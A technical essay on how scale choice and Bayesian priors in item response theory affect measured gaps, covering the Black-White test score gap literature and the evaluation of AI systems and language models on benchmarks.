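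The most thorough test of rescaling concerns the gap in reading scores between Black and white pupils in the United States. Earlier research had found a modest gap at the start of kindergarten that grew quickly by third grade. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) searched for order-preserving rescalings that minimized or maximized this growth, and for the scale on which an early test best predicted a later one. They used data from a national study of 11,414 children (ECLS-K) and from the Peabody reading test, with nearly 3,000 children in each grade. They measured the gap as the difference between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations for that grade.

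| Test | Scale | Kindergarten gap | Third-grade gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLS-K | original | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | smallest growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| ECLS-K | largest growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| ECLS-K | best prediction | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Peabody | original | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Peabody | smallest growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Peabody | largest growth | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Peabody | best prediction | 0.24 | 0.19 |

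The smallest-growth and largest-growth scales are extreme by design. For the Peabody test, they are close to step functions, with many scores almost equal and then a sudden jump. Bond and Lang consider them likely implausible. The best-prediction scales are more persuasive, because Bond and Lang chose them without looking at the gap. On the Peabody test, such a scale turned a large increase in the gap into a slight decrease. One weakness is that kindergarten scores provide little information about how to space the top of the scale, because about 18% of third graders scored higher than any kindergartner.

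White pupils had the higher average in every row, although the gap of 0.06 is small enough to be due to chance. The choice of scale therefore affected the direction of the gap much less than its growth. This fits a 1966 warning from the psychologist Thorndike, which Bond and Lang quote. He said that assuming equal units usually does little harm in rough studies of how variables are related, but matters much more for something as fragile as a change in scores.

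One measurement expert told Bond and Lang that colleagues reacted to the paper with either "that is deeply disturbing" or "that cannot be important". According to Bond and Lang, most psychometricians accept Lord's argument, and users of the Rasch model are more likely to believe in interval scales. Ballou found a wider range of opinion, including psychometricians who call the ability scale both interval and arbitrary.

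### Methods that need only an order

Evaluators who read capability estimates only as rankings can still use a statistical model. *Mokken scaling*, which Robert Mokken set out in 1971, assumes that the chance of success on every item rises with ability and that the curves showing this rise for different items don't cross. It assumes nothing else about the shape of the curves. Both assumptions still hold after any increasing transformation of ability.

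Mokken scaling uses a coefficient called Loevinger's H to measure how consistently items rank systems. Suppose 80 of 100 systems pass an easy item and 40 pass a hard one. If the two results were unrelated, about 8 systems would pass the hard item but fail the easy one. If only 2 do, H is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. H is 1 when no system passes the hard item but fails the easy one.

Roskam, van den Wollenberg and Jansen, in *The Mokken Scale*, object that H also depends on properties of the item set unrelated to whether the curves cross. They also argue that Mokken's conditions are too weak to support a ranking of people that doesn't depend on which items the tester chose, and that only the Rasch model supports one. If they are right, some users of rankings need the Rasch model even though they make no claim about distances.

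A ranking also requires that systems differ in only one ability, because rescaling cannot order two systems when each does better on a different kind of question.

### A beta prior without equal intervals

*Estimating abilities* (Lewis, 1981) combines an ordinal definition of ability with beta priors. The tester orders the items from easiest to hardest, and the person's chance of success must not rise from one item to the next. Lewis defines ability as the number of items on which that chance is at least 0.5.

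On the three tasks with difficulties of −2, 0 and 2, agent C has an ability of 3, because its success rates are 99%, 95% and 72%. Agents A and B both have an ability of 2, although B does better than A on every task. Adding tasks of intermediate difficulty could separate them, but the levels would still show only the agents' order, because the gap between levels 1 and 2 might not equal the gap between levels 2 and 3.

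The prior starts with a beta distribution for the chance of success on each item and then rules out every combination that breaks the order of difficulty. If all the distributions are Beta(1,1), this is the same as drawing the chances independently and sorting them from highest to lowest. Each draw has an even chance of being at least 0.5, so the prior for ability is the same as for the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With four items, the probabilities are:

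| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1/16 | 4/16 | 6/16 | 4/16 | 1/16 |

Any other symmetric beta distribution gives the same result if all the items share it, because it also puts half its probability above 0.5. Larger parameters still matter because they represent more prior information, so the test results change the estimate less. In an example with ten items and two correct answers, one prior gave a roughly 90% interval from level 1 to level 5. A prior with almost the same distribution for ability but larger parameters gave 1 to 6.

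Lewis's estimates also depend on which items a person gets right. In another ten-item example, the prior probability of an ability of 5 or more was 0.592. It fell to 0.426 for a person who got only the four easiest items right, and to 0.524 for someone who got only items 2, 3, 4 and 5 right. The Rasch model would give these two people the same estimate because they have the same total score.

Lewis shows that an evaluator can use a bounded scale and a beta prior without assuming equal intervals between levels. The scale runs from 0 to the number of items, and the prior influences the estimates as any prior does. We could relabel the levels with any other increasing numbers without changing the probability of reaching a given level. But the posterior mean depends on the labels, so an evaluator who wants only ordinal conclusions should report the median or an interval.

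### What rank comparisons leave out

Comparing ranks avoids the choice of spacing, but a gap can change even when the rank comparison doesn't. Bond and Lang illustrate this with four skill levels, from *a* at the bottom to *d* at the top. Two Black pupils score *a* and *c*, and two white pupils score *b* and *c*. A year later every pupil has moved up one level, so the Black pupils score *b* and *d*, and the white pupils score *c* and *d*.

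The pupils' ranks are the same in both years. If the levels are equally spaced, the difference between the groups' averages is also unchanged. But if *b* and *c* are almost the same, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to nearly zero. If instead *a* and *b* are almost the same, and so are *c* and *d*, the gap rises from nearly zero to 1.15. We can use ranks to tell who is ahead, but not to establish that a lead has stayed the same size.

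Penney (2017), in *Test Score Measurement and the Black-White Test Score Gap*, proposes a way to normalise test scores that gives the same result after any increasing transformation, and argues that the normalised scores have interval properties under fairly weak assumptions. The interval claim depends on those assumptions, because invariance alone doesn't make a scale interval. Percentile ranks are also invariant but, as Ballou notes, they are not an interval scale.

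### Between an order and equal intervals

People who can't show that a scale has equal intervals may still know something about its spacing. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, argues that the usual choice between ordinal and interval scales leaves out this common situation.

Suppose a researcher knows that no step on a scale is three or more times as large as any other. The scale still isn't interval, but many increasing transformations are no longer acceptable. The researcher can also order some differences. For example, a rise of four levels must be larger than a rise of one level, because each of the four steps is more than a third the size of the single step.

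Larroulet Philippi also describes a scale that allows only *concave* transformations, which never stretch the upper part of the scale relative to the lower part. Suppose two groups of minerals have hardness levels of 2, 3, 4 and 3, 3, 3, so their averages are equal. On an ordinal scale we could square the levels, which gives the first group the higher average, or take their square roots, which gives the second group the higher average. If the scale allows only concave transformations, the first group's average can never be higher than the second's.

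Ballou suspects that test scales compress high scores, and the same reasoning applies there in the other direction. If we are sure that the log-odds scale either compresses the top or leaves it alone, moving to the correct scale can't shrink the upper gaps relative to the lower ones. C's lead over B is already larger than B's lead over A in log-odds (1.56 against 1.39), so it must be larger on the correct scale too, though we still couldn't say by how much.

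Larroulet Philippi argues that the ban on averaging ordinal scores makes sense only if the researcher is certain that the intervals are wildly uneven, and that hardly anyone has evidence for this. A defender of the ban can reply that calling a scale ordinal means only that the researcher knows nothing about the intervals. Larroulet Philippi answers that such complete ignorance is also rare. This seems right for a well-studied scale such as mineral hardness, where physical measurements give some idea of the spacing. It is less clear for a newly fitted ability scale, because the test results don't provide this information.

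Partial knowledge of the spacing may also be too weak to support a given comparison. Knowing that no step is three times as large as another wouldn't help us choose between Lord's two scales, because both meet that condition, at least for whole-unit steps between θ = −2 and θ = 2. Ballou's rescaling was only gently curved, yet it changed the relative growth of high and low scorers from 0.95 to 7.90. A researcher comparing growth would therefore need to know the spacing quite precisely.

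## Does the choice of prior change the scale or only the estimates?

A normal prior usually comes with an unbounded scale and a beta prior with a bounded one, so an evaluator who switches from one to the other often changes both the scale and the prior. Changing the scale gives every ability a new number but does not change the predictions, provided the evaluator also converts the prior and the response functions to the new scale. If the evaluator instead chooses a different prior, the predictions can change because the evaluator starts with different beliefs about ability before seeing any results. Putting an upper limit on a scale without adjusting the response functions rules out some abilities.

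### A bounded model in log-odds

β³-IRT, the bounded model of Chen and colleagues, is an example of a new scale for an old curve. For an ability θ, a difficulty δ and a discrimination a, its expected response P has these odds:

P/(1 − P) = [(θ/(1 − θ)) ÷ (δ/(1 − δ))]^a

Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction and the power into a multiplication:

logit P = a(logit θ − logit δ)

P = σ(a(logit θ − logit δ))

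This is the two-parameter logistic model, with logit θ as the ability and logit δ as the difficulty. For example, an ability of 0.9 becomes 2.20 and a difficulty of 0.5 becomes 0. With a discrimination of 2, the expected response is σ(4.39), or 0.99, the same as on the bounded scale.

Chen and colleagues say the bounded model predicts better than an unbounded one because its curves take a variety of shapes, but after this conversion the two models have exactly the same curves. The shapes look different only because the bounded scale compresses the ends of the log-odds scale. On the log-odds scale, any item with a discrimination of 1 has a slope of 0.25 at its midpoint. On the bounded scale, the midpoint slope is 1 for such an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and 2.8 for one with a difficulty of 0.9.

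We also have to convert the priors from the bounded scale to log-odds, by multiplying their densities by θ(1 − θ), the rate at which θ changes as the log-odds change. Beta(1,1) is flat on the bounded scale, but in log-odds it becomes the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of 1.81. Beta(2,2) becomes a narrower bell with a standard deviation of 1.14. The standard normal prior is close to Beta(2.5,2.5), whose standard deviation in log-odds is 0.99. In some of their computations, Chen and colleagues replace beta distributions with *logit-normal* ones, which are normal in log-odds.

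β³-IRT still differs from the unbounded rival in how far responses scatter around their expected value. Suppose one test-taker has an ability of 0.5 and faces an item with a difficulty of 0.2, while another has an ability of 0.94 and faces a difficulty of 0.8. Both are 1.39 above the item in log-odds, and both have an expected response of 0.8. In β³-IRT, the standard deviation of the response is 0.20 for the first and 0.25 for the second. In Noel and Dauvier's model it is 0.21 for both, because only the difference between ability and difficulty matters.

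With continuous responses, this scatter could help fix the origin of β³-IRT's scale, because adding a constant to every ability and difficulty in log-odds would change the spread of the responses but not their expected values. The scatter wouldn't fix the distances, because an evaluator can stretch the scale with any increasing function and rewrite the whole model, including the scatter, to match. With pass-or-fail responses, the difference in spread disappears, because the chance of a pass fully describes such a response.

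Not every bounded model is a logistic model on another scale. In the two-parameter logistic model, the log-odds of success on any item are a straight-line function of the log-odds on any other, whatever scale is used for ability. Choi shows that in the Cognitive Trait Model, which is bounded, this holds only for items of the same steepness. Take three agents with abilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on Choi's scale. On an item with a steepness of 5, the gap in log-odds between the first two agents is 0.51 times the gap between the last two, but on an item with a steepness of 10 it is 0.42 times. In the two-parameter logistic model, this ratio is the same for every item. Choosing Choi's model for items of varying steepness therefore changes the predictions, whatever the prior.

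### Twenty passes out of twenty

We can isolate the prior's effect by changing only the prior and keeping the logistic curve. For example, an agent might attempt 20 items, each with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and pass them all. If its probability of passing each item is p, its ability is the log-odds of p, and the probability of 20 passes is p²⁰.

Under Beta(1,1), the posterior density of the success rate is proportional to p²⁰, which is highest at p = 1, so the most probable success rate is 100%. In log-odds, the converted prior adds a factor of p(1 − p), so the posterior density is proportional to p²¹(1 − p). It peaks at p = 21/22, a success rate of 95.5% and an ability of 3.04.

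The evaluator's beliefs are the same in both calculations. The peak moves because a density measures probability per unit of the scale. Converting to log-odds stretches the top of the success-rate scale, which spreads the probability there more thinly.

| Estimate after 20 passes | Beta(1,1) prior | N(0,1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Peak on the log-odds scale | 3.04 (95.5%) | 2.13 (89%) |
| Peak on the success-rate scale | 100% | 92% |
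| Median on either scale | 3.39 (96.8%) | 2.19 (90%) |

Converting between success rate and log-odds preserves order, so the posterior median and percentile intervals represent the same abilities on either scale. The mean depends on the scale. Under Beta(1,1), the mean success rate is 95.5%, but the mean ability in log-odds is 3.60, which corresponds to a success rate of 97.3%.

An evaluator who compared peaks would report 100% on the bounded scale and 89% on the unbounded one. The medians are 96.8% and 90%, so the prior accounts for about 7 of the 11 percentage points between the peaks.

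The choice of estimate can matter a great deal on a short test. In Choi's law school admission data, 298 of 1,000 people answered all five questions correctly. On the same bounded scale, their estimated ability was 67% of mastery by the posterior mean, 75% by the posterior peak and 100% by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior.

Choi also warns that an estimate at the end of a bounded scale is easier to overlook than an infinite one, since 0 and 1 look like ordinary results. In one simulated test of 20 questions with guessing, maximum likelihood gave 51 people an ability of exactly 0, though only one person got every question wrong.

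### The spread of a prior and its tails

The peak is 3.04 under Beta(1,1) and 2.13 under N(0,1), mostly because Beta(1,1) is wider rather than because it is a beta distribution. A normal prior with the same standard deviation as Beta(1,1), 1.81, gives a peak of 3.03.

The prior's shape matters more for extreme abilities. Far from the centre, the density of Beta(1,1) falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each extra unit of log-odds, and that of Beta(2,2) by about 7.4. A normal density falls by a larger factor with each further unit. For N(0,1), the factor is 33 between 3 and 4, and 90 between 4 and 5. The table shows the prior probability of very high success rates on an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

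| Prior | Standard deviation in log-odds | Success rate above 95% | Success rate above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 1 | 0.16% | 0.0002% |
| Beta(2,2) | 1.14 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| Beta(1,1) | 1.81 | 5% | 1% |
| N(0,10²) | 10 | 38% | 32% |

An evaluator with an N(0,1) prior is therefore almost certain in advance that no agent will pass such an item more than 99% of the time. If an agent passes 200 items out of 200, the posterior distribution of its ability in log-odds peaks at 5.30 under Beta(1,1), 4.89 under the normal prior of equal spread, and 3.91 under N(0,1). The gap between the first two grows from 0.01 after 20 passes to 0.41 after 200, because the estimates reach the range where the tails of the two priors differ.

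A wide normal prior can look uninformative in log-odds but still strongly favor extreme success rates. N(0,10²), a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10, is almost flat around 0 in log-odds. Yet before any testing, it puts about 77% of its probability on success rates below 5% or above 95%. After 20 passes, the posterior peaks at log-odds of 5.83, a success rate of 99.7%.

### A ceiling halfway up the curve

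In β³-IRT, success becomes certain as ability approaches the top of the scale. In Burden and colleagues' Animal-AI measurement layout, by contrast, an unbiased agent at the upper limit of navigation ability has a performance of σ(5.3 − 5.3), or 50%, when the farthest reward is straight ahead. If the reward is the same distance behind the agent, the layout treats it as 7.95 units away, and performance drops to 7%.

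Prunty and colleagues illustrate a capability with a high jumper who clears every bar up to two metres and none above that. For such a jumper, the highest bar in a competition would be a reasonable upper limit for what the competition can show. In the layout, however, a capability is the demand that an agent meets half the time. An agent that meets the hardest demand every time therefore has a capability above the top of the scale.

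The prior gives those higher abilities a probability of zero, which stays at zero however many distant rewards the agent reaches. Two agents with true abilities of 7 and 10 would both get estimates just below 5.3, so the gap between them would almost vanish. β³-IRT also makes gaps look small near the top of its scale, but converting its abilities to log-odds restores them, whereas no conversion can restore a gap that the layout has removed.

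Under the published formula, the limit on visual ability restricts predictions even more. The limit is 1.9, and the largest possible reward has a demand of 0, so the best possible visual performance is σ(1.9), or 87%. The layout multiplies this by navigation performance, so it can't predict a success rate above 87% on any task, but the competition's winner succeeded on 99% of tasks. The noise term, as printed, can't make up the difference, because it only lowers the prediction for a strong agent.

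The study with artificial agents also suggests that ceilings do harm. One agent passed every task, so predicting its results from its overall success rate gave an average squared error of 0. The layout's error was 0.022, about the same as the error from giving every success a probability of 85%. Burden and colleagues think this is probably because the layout started from an uninformative prior, so Bayes's rule could never completely rule out failure.

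That kind of doubt should have been tiny by then. The layout's data already included about 1,750 tasks that the agent had passed, which would leave a failure probability of less than 1 in 1,700 under a Beta(1,1) prior on a plain success rate. There was also little doubt about the agent's profile, since its estimated navigation ability was 56, the top of the range, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The ceilings are therefore a more likely cause of the error than the uninformative prior.

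The size of this effect is uncertain, however, because the published description can't match the program exactly. An estimate can't lie outside the range of its prior, yet the paper reports this agent's memory ability as 4.8, with an upper limit of 4.4, and its object permanence as 50, with an upper limit of 48.4. The code, which is due to be released on publication, would show which limits and formulas produced the results.

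Later layouts treat the top of the scale differently. In the Melting Pot layout of Tešić and colleagues, each ability is the probability of meeting a demand, so the upper limit of 1 does no harm because an agent there always meets the demand. Prunty and colleagues compare capability with difficulty through the logarithm of their ratio and put no upper limit on capability. Their prior makes a capability above the hardest demand level very unlikely, but enough successes at that level can still move the estimate above it, which would be impossible if the prior gave those values zero probability.

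The original layout could also keep its units and raise the limit. An unbiased agent needs a navigation ability of 8.2 to reach 95% navigation performance when the farthest reward is in front of it, and 10.9 when the reward is behind it. A limit of 11 would allow for both, but the flat prior would then be twice as wide, which would also affect the uncertain estimates in the middle of the table.

### When the results also set the scale

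So far we have treated the item difficulties as known. But evaluators often have to estimate them from the same results as the abilities, and then the prior helps set the scale itself. The average system ends up near 0 under an N(0,1) prior and near 0.5 under a Beta(2,2) prior, as in Choi's simulations.

The prior can determine the distances between abilities if the items' curves may take any increasing shape. Suppose three systems are at the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles of a population. If the evaluator assumes that abilities follow N(0,1), the systems have abilities of about 0, 1 and 2, and the two gaps are about equal. If the evaluator assumes a flat distribution from 0 to 1, the abilities are 0.50, 0.84 and 0.98, and the first gap is about two and a half times the second. The item curves change shape to compensate, so both versions fit the results equally well.

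Logistic curves leave less freedom in choosing the population distribution, because a distribution that conflicts with them makes the model fit worse. The results therefore provide some evidence about which distribution goes with logistic curves. But this is evidence only about the combination, since stretching the curves and the distribution together would fit just as well.

Neither a normal nor a beta prior makes a scale an interval scale. Even if we knew that abilities in a population were normally distributed on some scale, equal steps on that scale might not be equal amounts of capability. To conclude that they were, we would also need a rule for when two differences are equal, such as the comparison with a harder task in the Rasch model.

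### Checking whether the prior produced a gap

An evaluator can check how much a result depends on the prior by repeating the analysis with other priors. Choi did this for the law school data, using four priors for the chance of guessing each question correctly. For one question, the estimate rose only from 0.40 under the most informative prior to 0.42 under a flat one. For the easiest question, which 92% of people answered correctly, it rose from 0.32 to 0.82. The responses evidently contain some information about guessing on the first question but very little on the second.

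The same check works for a gap between AI systems. Suppose agents D, E and F each attempt 20 items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. D passes 5, E passes 15 and F passes all 20. The table gives the peak of each posterior in log-odds, so only the prior changes from row to row.

| Prior | E's ability | F's ability | Gap from D to E | Gap from E to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 0.88 | 2.13 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
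| Beta(2,2) | 0.89 | 2.40 | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| N(0,1.81²) | 1.02 | 3.03 | 2.04 | 2.01 |
| Beta(1,1) | 0.98 | 3.04 | 1.96 | 2.06 |
| N(0,10²) | 1.10 | 5.83 | 2.19 | 4.74 |

The gap from D to E stays between 1.75 and 2.19, but the gap from E to F nearly quadruples. The E-to-F gap is smaller than the D-to-E gap under N(0,1) but slightly larger under Beta(1,1). F did better than E on this test, but the prior largely determines the size of F's lead, because a perfect record puts no upper limit on F's ability.

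Harder items would make the estimates depend less on the prior. Suppose F also attempts 20 items with a difficulty of 3 and passes 10. Its estimated ability is then 2.71 under N(0,1), 3.01 under Beta(1,1) and 3.16 under N(0,10²). The gap from E to F lies between 1.83 and 2.06 under these priors, instead of between 1.25 and 4.74.

The check should vary the priors' width as well as their family, because comparing Beta(1,1) with a normal prior of equal spread would have suggested that the prior hardly mattered here. The evaluator should also use the same scale and kind of estimate throughout. Otherwise, switching from the posterior's peak in log-odds to its peak in success rate could look like an effect of the prior. If the evaluator re-estimates the items in each analysis, the scale's origin and unit may also move, so the evaluator should first align the scales using shared items, or compare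 ratios of gaps.

As a separate check, the evaluator can keep the prior fixed and change the scale, converting the posterior medians from log-odds to success rates and comparing the gaps again. If the gaps are steady across priors but their order by size changes after this conversion, the spacing of the scale causes the change, and more test results won't remove it.

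## Does a bounded scale measure capability better?

A bounded scale may be easier to interpret than an unbounded one without giving more accurate estimates. Choi compared the Cognitive Trait Model, whose scale runs from 0 for ignorance to 1 for mastery, with logistic models and found that neither type was better overall. Chen and colleagues found that β³-IRT, another bounded model, predicted students' answers better than an unbounded model in all 33 courses they studied. That difference probably comes from how they fitted the two models, because both use the same curve.

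### Why a tie wasn't guaranteed

If a bounded model is only a logistic model with relabelled abilities, a tie is certain. That is true of the Cognitive Trait Model only when all the items are equally steep. For an item with steepness α, the log-odds of success are

log(P/(1 − P)) = c − log[1/(e^(αθ) − 1) − 1/(e^α − 1)]

where c depends on the item but not on the person's ability θ. If every item has the same α, everything after c is the same function of θ for every item. We can treat that function as a new ability, and the formula becomes the Rasch model. If α varies, the function changes from item to item, so no single rescaling of ability makes all the curves logistic.

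The two-parameter version of the model lets steepness vary, and the three-parameter version also allows for guessing. In both, an answer can narrow the ability estimate by a different amount than it would in a logistic model. Either this model or the logistic one could have performed better, so Choi's failure to find an advantage is informative.

### Three simulations

Choi's first simulation tested whether a bounded scale separates strong test-takers better when a test is too easy for them. Choi generated the answers with a logistic model, which favours the logistic side of the comparison. The items stayed the same while the population's average ability rose from 0 to 3, until about a quarter of test-takers had perfect scores.

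| Average ability | Perfect scores | Distinct estimates in top fifth (logistic / bounded) | Rank correlation with true ability in top fifth (logistic / bounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 369 / 368 | 0.545 / 0.537 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 113 / 113 | 0.375 / 0.367 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 43.3 / 43.3 | 0.276 / 0.281 |

Both models lose distinct estimates at the same rate. People who answer every item correctly have identical results, so no model can separate them.

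The second simulation placed the same 200 people in increasingly strong populations. Their estimates moved by 69% of the spread of scores on the bounded scale and by 71% on the logistic scale, so the estimates were not stable on either one.

In the third simulation, 1,500 learners improved over four occasions, and Choi kept the item parameters fixed after the first calibration. The rank correlation with true ability on the last occasion was 0.831 for the bounded model and 0.830 for the logistic one. For individual gains, the correlations were 0.850 and 0.855. Each model missed 0.2% of the real growth.

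The bounded model did slightly better at estimating how often people guess correctly. Changing the prior moved its guessing estimates by 0.103 on average, against 0.140 for the logistic model. The bounded model's guessing rate is the chance of success at an ability of 0, which a person can have, while the logistic model's is the limit of the curve at minus infinity, where there are no test-takers. But guessing estimates have little effect on people's scores. In another simulation with the bounded model, using the true guessing rates reduced the typical error in ability only from 0.0831 to 0.0825.

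### The limits of rank correlation

Rank correlations depend only on order, so they stay the same after any increasing transformation of the estimates. If two models order people identically, their rank correlations with true ability are equal, even if one model's estimates are far too low. Choi noticed that these correlations often agreed to four decimal places when the prior changed, and concluded that the measure was insensitive to the change.

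A high rank correlation between two models is no more helpful, because it doesn't show which model is more accurate, and both could be wrong in the same way. Choi's 2022 article reported a perfect correlation of 1.000 between bounded and logistic estimates. When Choi repeated the simulation 20 times, the correlation was always between 0.9998 and 0.9999, and it should be below 1 for two different curves.

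Low correlations can also be misleading. In the law school admission data, the estimates from the two-parameter versions of the models had a rank correlation of 0.92. The test had only five questions, and the 1,000 people produced just 30 different patterns of answers, so a few disagreements about how to rank the patterns affect many people. For example, among people with three correct answers, the logistic model ranks those who got questions 1, 3 and 5 right highest, while the bounded model ranks those who got questions 1, 4 and 5 right highest.

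*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* also relies on rank correlations, comparing how language models rank on college-level and high-school chemistry tests. The rank correlation was 0.44 for raw accuracy and 0.90 for logistic ability estimates. This is a good reason to rank models by ability instead of accuracy. It doesn't help choose between a bounded and an unbounded scale, because converting every ability to a number between 0 and 1 with σ would leave the 0.90 unchanged.

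### Errors in predicted scores

Choi compared the models using the *domain score*, the expected proportion of a whole set of items that a person would get right. It allows a fair comparison because it has a true value and means the same in both models. Each model predicts it by averaging its response curves over the items, and then over the posterior distribution of the person's ability.

Choi first used this measure on data generated by the bounded model. The typical error was 0.0733 for the bounded model and 0.0734 for the logistic one, so the bounded model had no real advantage even on data it had generated. Choi then used a logistic model to generate 1,500 people's answers to 25 items, and repeated each condition 20 times.

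| Condition | Bounded | Logistic | Raw proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items, calibration population | 0.0764 | 0.0749 | 0.0831 |
| Only 12 easy items | 0.1042 | 0.1001 | 0.2378 |
| All items, population with an average ability of 3 | 0.0684 | 0.0941 | 0.0542 |

Within each condition, one model did best in all 20 repetitions, so chance doesn't explain the differences. The logistic model's small lead in the first two rows isn't surprising, because it generated the data. The raw proportion did very badly on the easy items because it treats success on them as success on the whole set.

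In the third row, the bounded model's error was 27% lower than the logistic model's, but the raw proportion was more accurate than both. Everyone answered all the items, so the proportions needed no correction, and a proportion near the ceiling varies little. For example, if someone has a 92% chance of passing each of 25 items, their proportion has a typical error of 0.054. Both models started from a prior that suited a much weaker population, which pulled their estimates down.

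Choi attributes the difference between the two models to this shrinkage, which has a limit under a Beta(2,2) prior but not under a normal one. Errors in the ability estimate also change the predicted score very little near the top of the bounded scale, where success is almost certain.

However, the two models differ in both their curves and their priors. To isolate the effect of the prior, we can keep the logistic curve and vary only the prior. Suppose an agent has a true ability of 3, which gives it a 95% chance of passing an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. It attempts 25 such items and passes 24. The table shows where the posterior for its ability peaks, in log-odds, under four priors.

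| Prior | Estimated ability | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| N(0,1) | 1.99 | 88% |
| Beta(2,2), converted to log-odds | 2.16 | 90% |
| N(0,1.81²) | 2.57 | 93% |
| N(3,1) | 3.09 | 96% |

The beta prior does better than N(0,1), but a wider normal prior does even better, and a normal prior centred on the stronger group is closest to the truth. Choi's third row is therefore good evidence against scoring a much stronger population with an N(0,1) prior, but weak evidence for a bounded scale.

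### New AI models and old calibration data

AI evaluators often face the situation in Choi's third row, because they estimate item difficulties from existing models and then score newer, stronger ones. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this problem by trying to predict a model's full score on each of 19 benchmarks from its results on 50 items. In one comparison, they tested new models similar to those used for calibration. In the other, they calibrated on the weakest half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%.

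| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportion correct on random items | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| P-IRT | 3.5 points | 5.1 points |
| GP-IRT | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| AIPW | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

P-IRT and GP-IRT, which use item response theory, clearly beat the raw proportion on similar models but not on stronger ones, the same pattern as in Choi's simulations. An overly strong prior can't be the whole explanation, because its influence should fade as results accumulate. With 200 items, P-IRT's error for stronger models was still 3.0 points, against 2.0 for the raw proportion. Item parameters estimated from weak models may be wrong for strong ones, and a bounded scale wouldn't fix that.

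Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) starts with the raw proportion on randomly chosen items. It then uses predictions based on other models' results to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. For stronger models, it modestly beat the raw proportion on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Its advantage comes from starting with the new model's own results.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* also found larger errors for newer models. The study calibrated the science benchmark ARC on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and then scored 322 later ones. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when the models were split at random. The error in predicted accuracy was 0.044, compared with 0.032. The later models were not necessarily much stronger, so this was a milder test than that of Zhang and colleagues. Neither study included a statistical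 model with a bounded ability scale.

### What holds the bounded scale in place

In practice, the prior and the calibration population fix the two ends of Choi's scale, although by definition the tasks do. This happens because the fit keeps the population's average ability near the prior's mean of 0.5. Using only the easier or harder half of the items changed people's estimates by at most 1.5% of their spread, compared with 69% when the population changed.

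An ability of 0.62 therefore means 62% of mastery on a scale set by the calibration group. If evaluators recalibrated a benchmark every year on the latest AI models, an old model's "share of mastery" would fall even though it could still do the same tasks. Fixing the item parameters prevents this drift on both logistic and bounded scales.

Choi argues that the bounded scale still has an advantage because others can check claims made on it. In the growth simulation, the average estimate was 0.156 higher than the average true ability. According to Choi, a logistic scale has no such error because its average is 0 by construction. But the average stays at 0 only if the evaluator restandardises every new group. If the item parameters stay fixed, as they did in that simulation, a later group's average on a logistic scale can also be too high or too low.

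### Ability and the share of tasks

Even with fixed items, a share of mastery usually differs from a share of tasks, by an amount that depends on how difficult the items are. The table compares the law school test with an invented test whose difficulties are evenly spread.

| Ability | Law school items correct | Law school items correct, guessing removed | Evenly spread items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
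| 0.2 | 55% | 33% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 89% | 82% |

The law school questions were easy, so the share of items answered correctly is well above the ability. On the invented test, the two differ by only about two percentage points. An evaluator can't assume that a real benchmark resembles the invented test, and making a test longer doesn't bring the share correct closer to the ability.

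An evaluator who wants to know what share of the tasks a system can do should report the domain score, as Choi recommends. A logistic model can also produce this score, so wanting a score between 0 and 1 isn't a strong reason to bound the ability scale.

Standard errors also need care in the bounded model. Evaluators often calculate them from the information in the responses, with more information giving a smaller error. In a logistic model, information falls towards zero when a person's ability is far above the items' difficulty, so the standard error grows. In the Cognitive Trait Model, the standard error shrinks as ability approaches 1, because every item's curve must reach exactly 100% there and information increases without limit. For example, an item with α = 10 and β = 0.5 supplies information of about 26 at an ability of 0.5 and 675 at 0.9999.

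The standard error therefore approaches zero for people with perfect scores, even though their ability is especially uncertain. Choi recommends reporting the posterior standard deviation instead. For people who answered all five law school questions correctly, it was 0.18 around an estimate of 0.67, so "67% of mastery" is quite uncertain.

### β³-IRT's results on 33 courses

Chen and colleagues used students' answers from an online learning platform to compare β³-IRT with Noel and Dauvier's unbounded model plus a discrimination parameter. They fitted both models to 90% of the answers in each course, predicted the other 10%, and repeated this 30 times.

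They scored the predictions by *log-loss*, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.693. When they averaged each student's attempts at a question, β³-IRT scored between 0.553 and 0.697 across courses, and the rival model between 0.627 and 1.002. β³-IRT had the lower log-loss in all 33 courses, both with averaged attempts and with first attempts only.

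But the rival model did worse than a constant prediction of 50% in 26 of the 33 courses. A well-fitted model with a parameter for every student and every question shouldn't do that, so something probably went wrong with its fit.

β³-IRT and the model it was compared with have the same mean curve in log-odds, so flexible curves can't explain β³-IRT's success. Chen and colleagues fitted both models by minimising log-loss, which depends only on the mean curve, so the best possible fit to the training answers was the same for both. Any difference must come from where the fitting started and how it proceeded over its 2,500 steps.

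β³-IRT and its rival started from very different values. β³-IRT started each student's ability near that student's success rate and used the answers to each question to set that question's starting difficulty. The printed formula for difficulty would make easy questions start as difficult ones, but this is probably a misprint. The rival's abilities and difficulties started as random draws from N(0,1).

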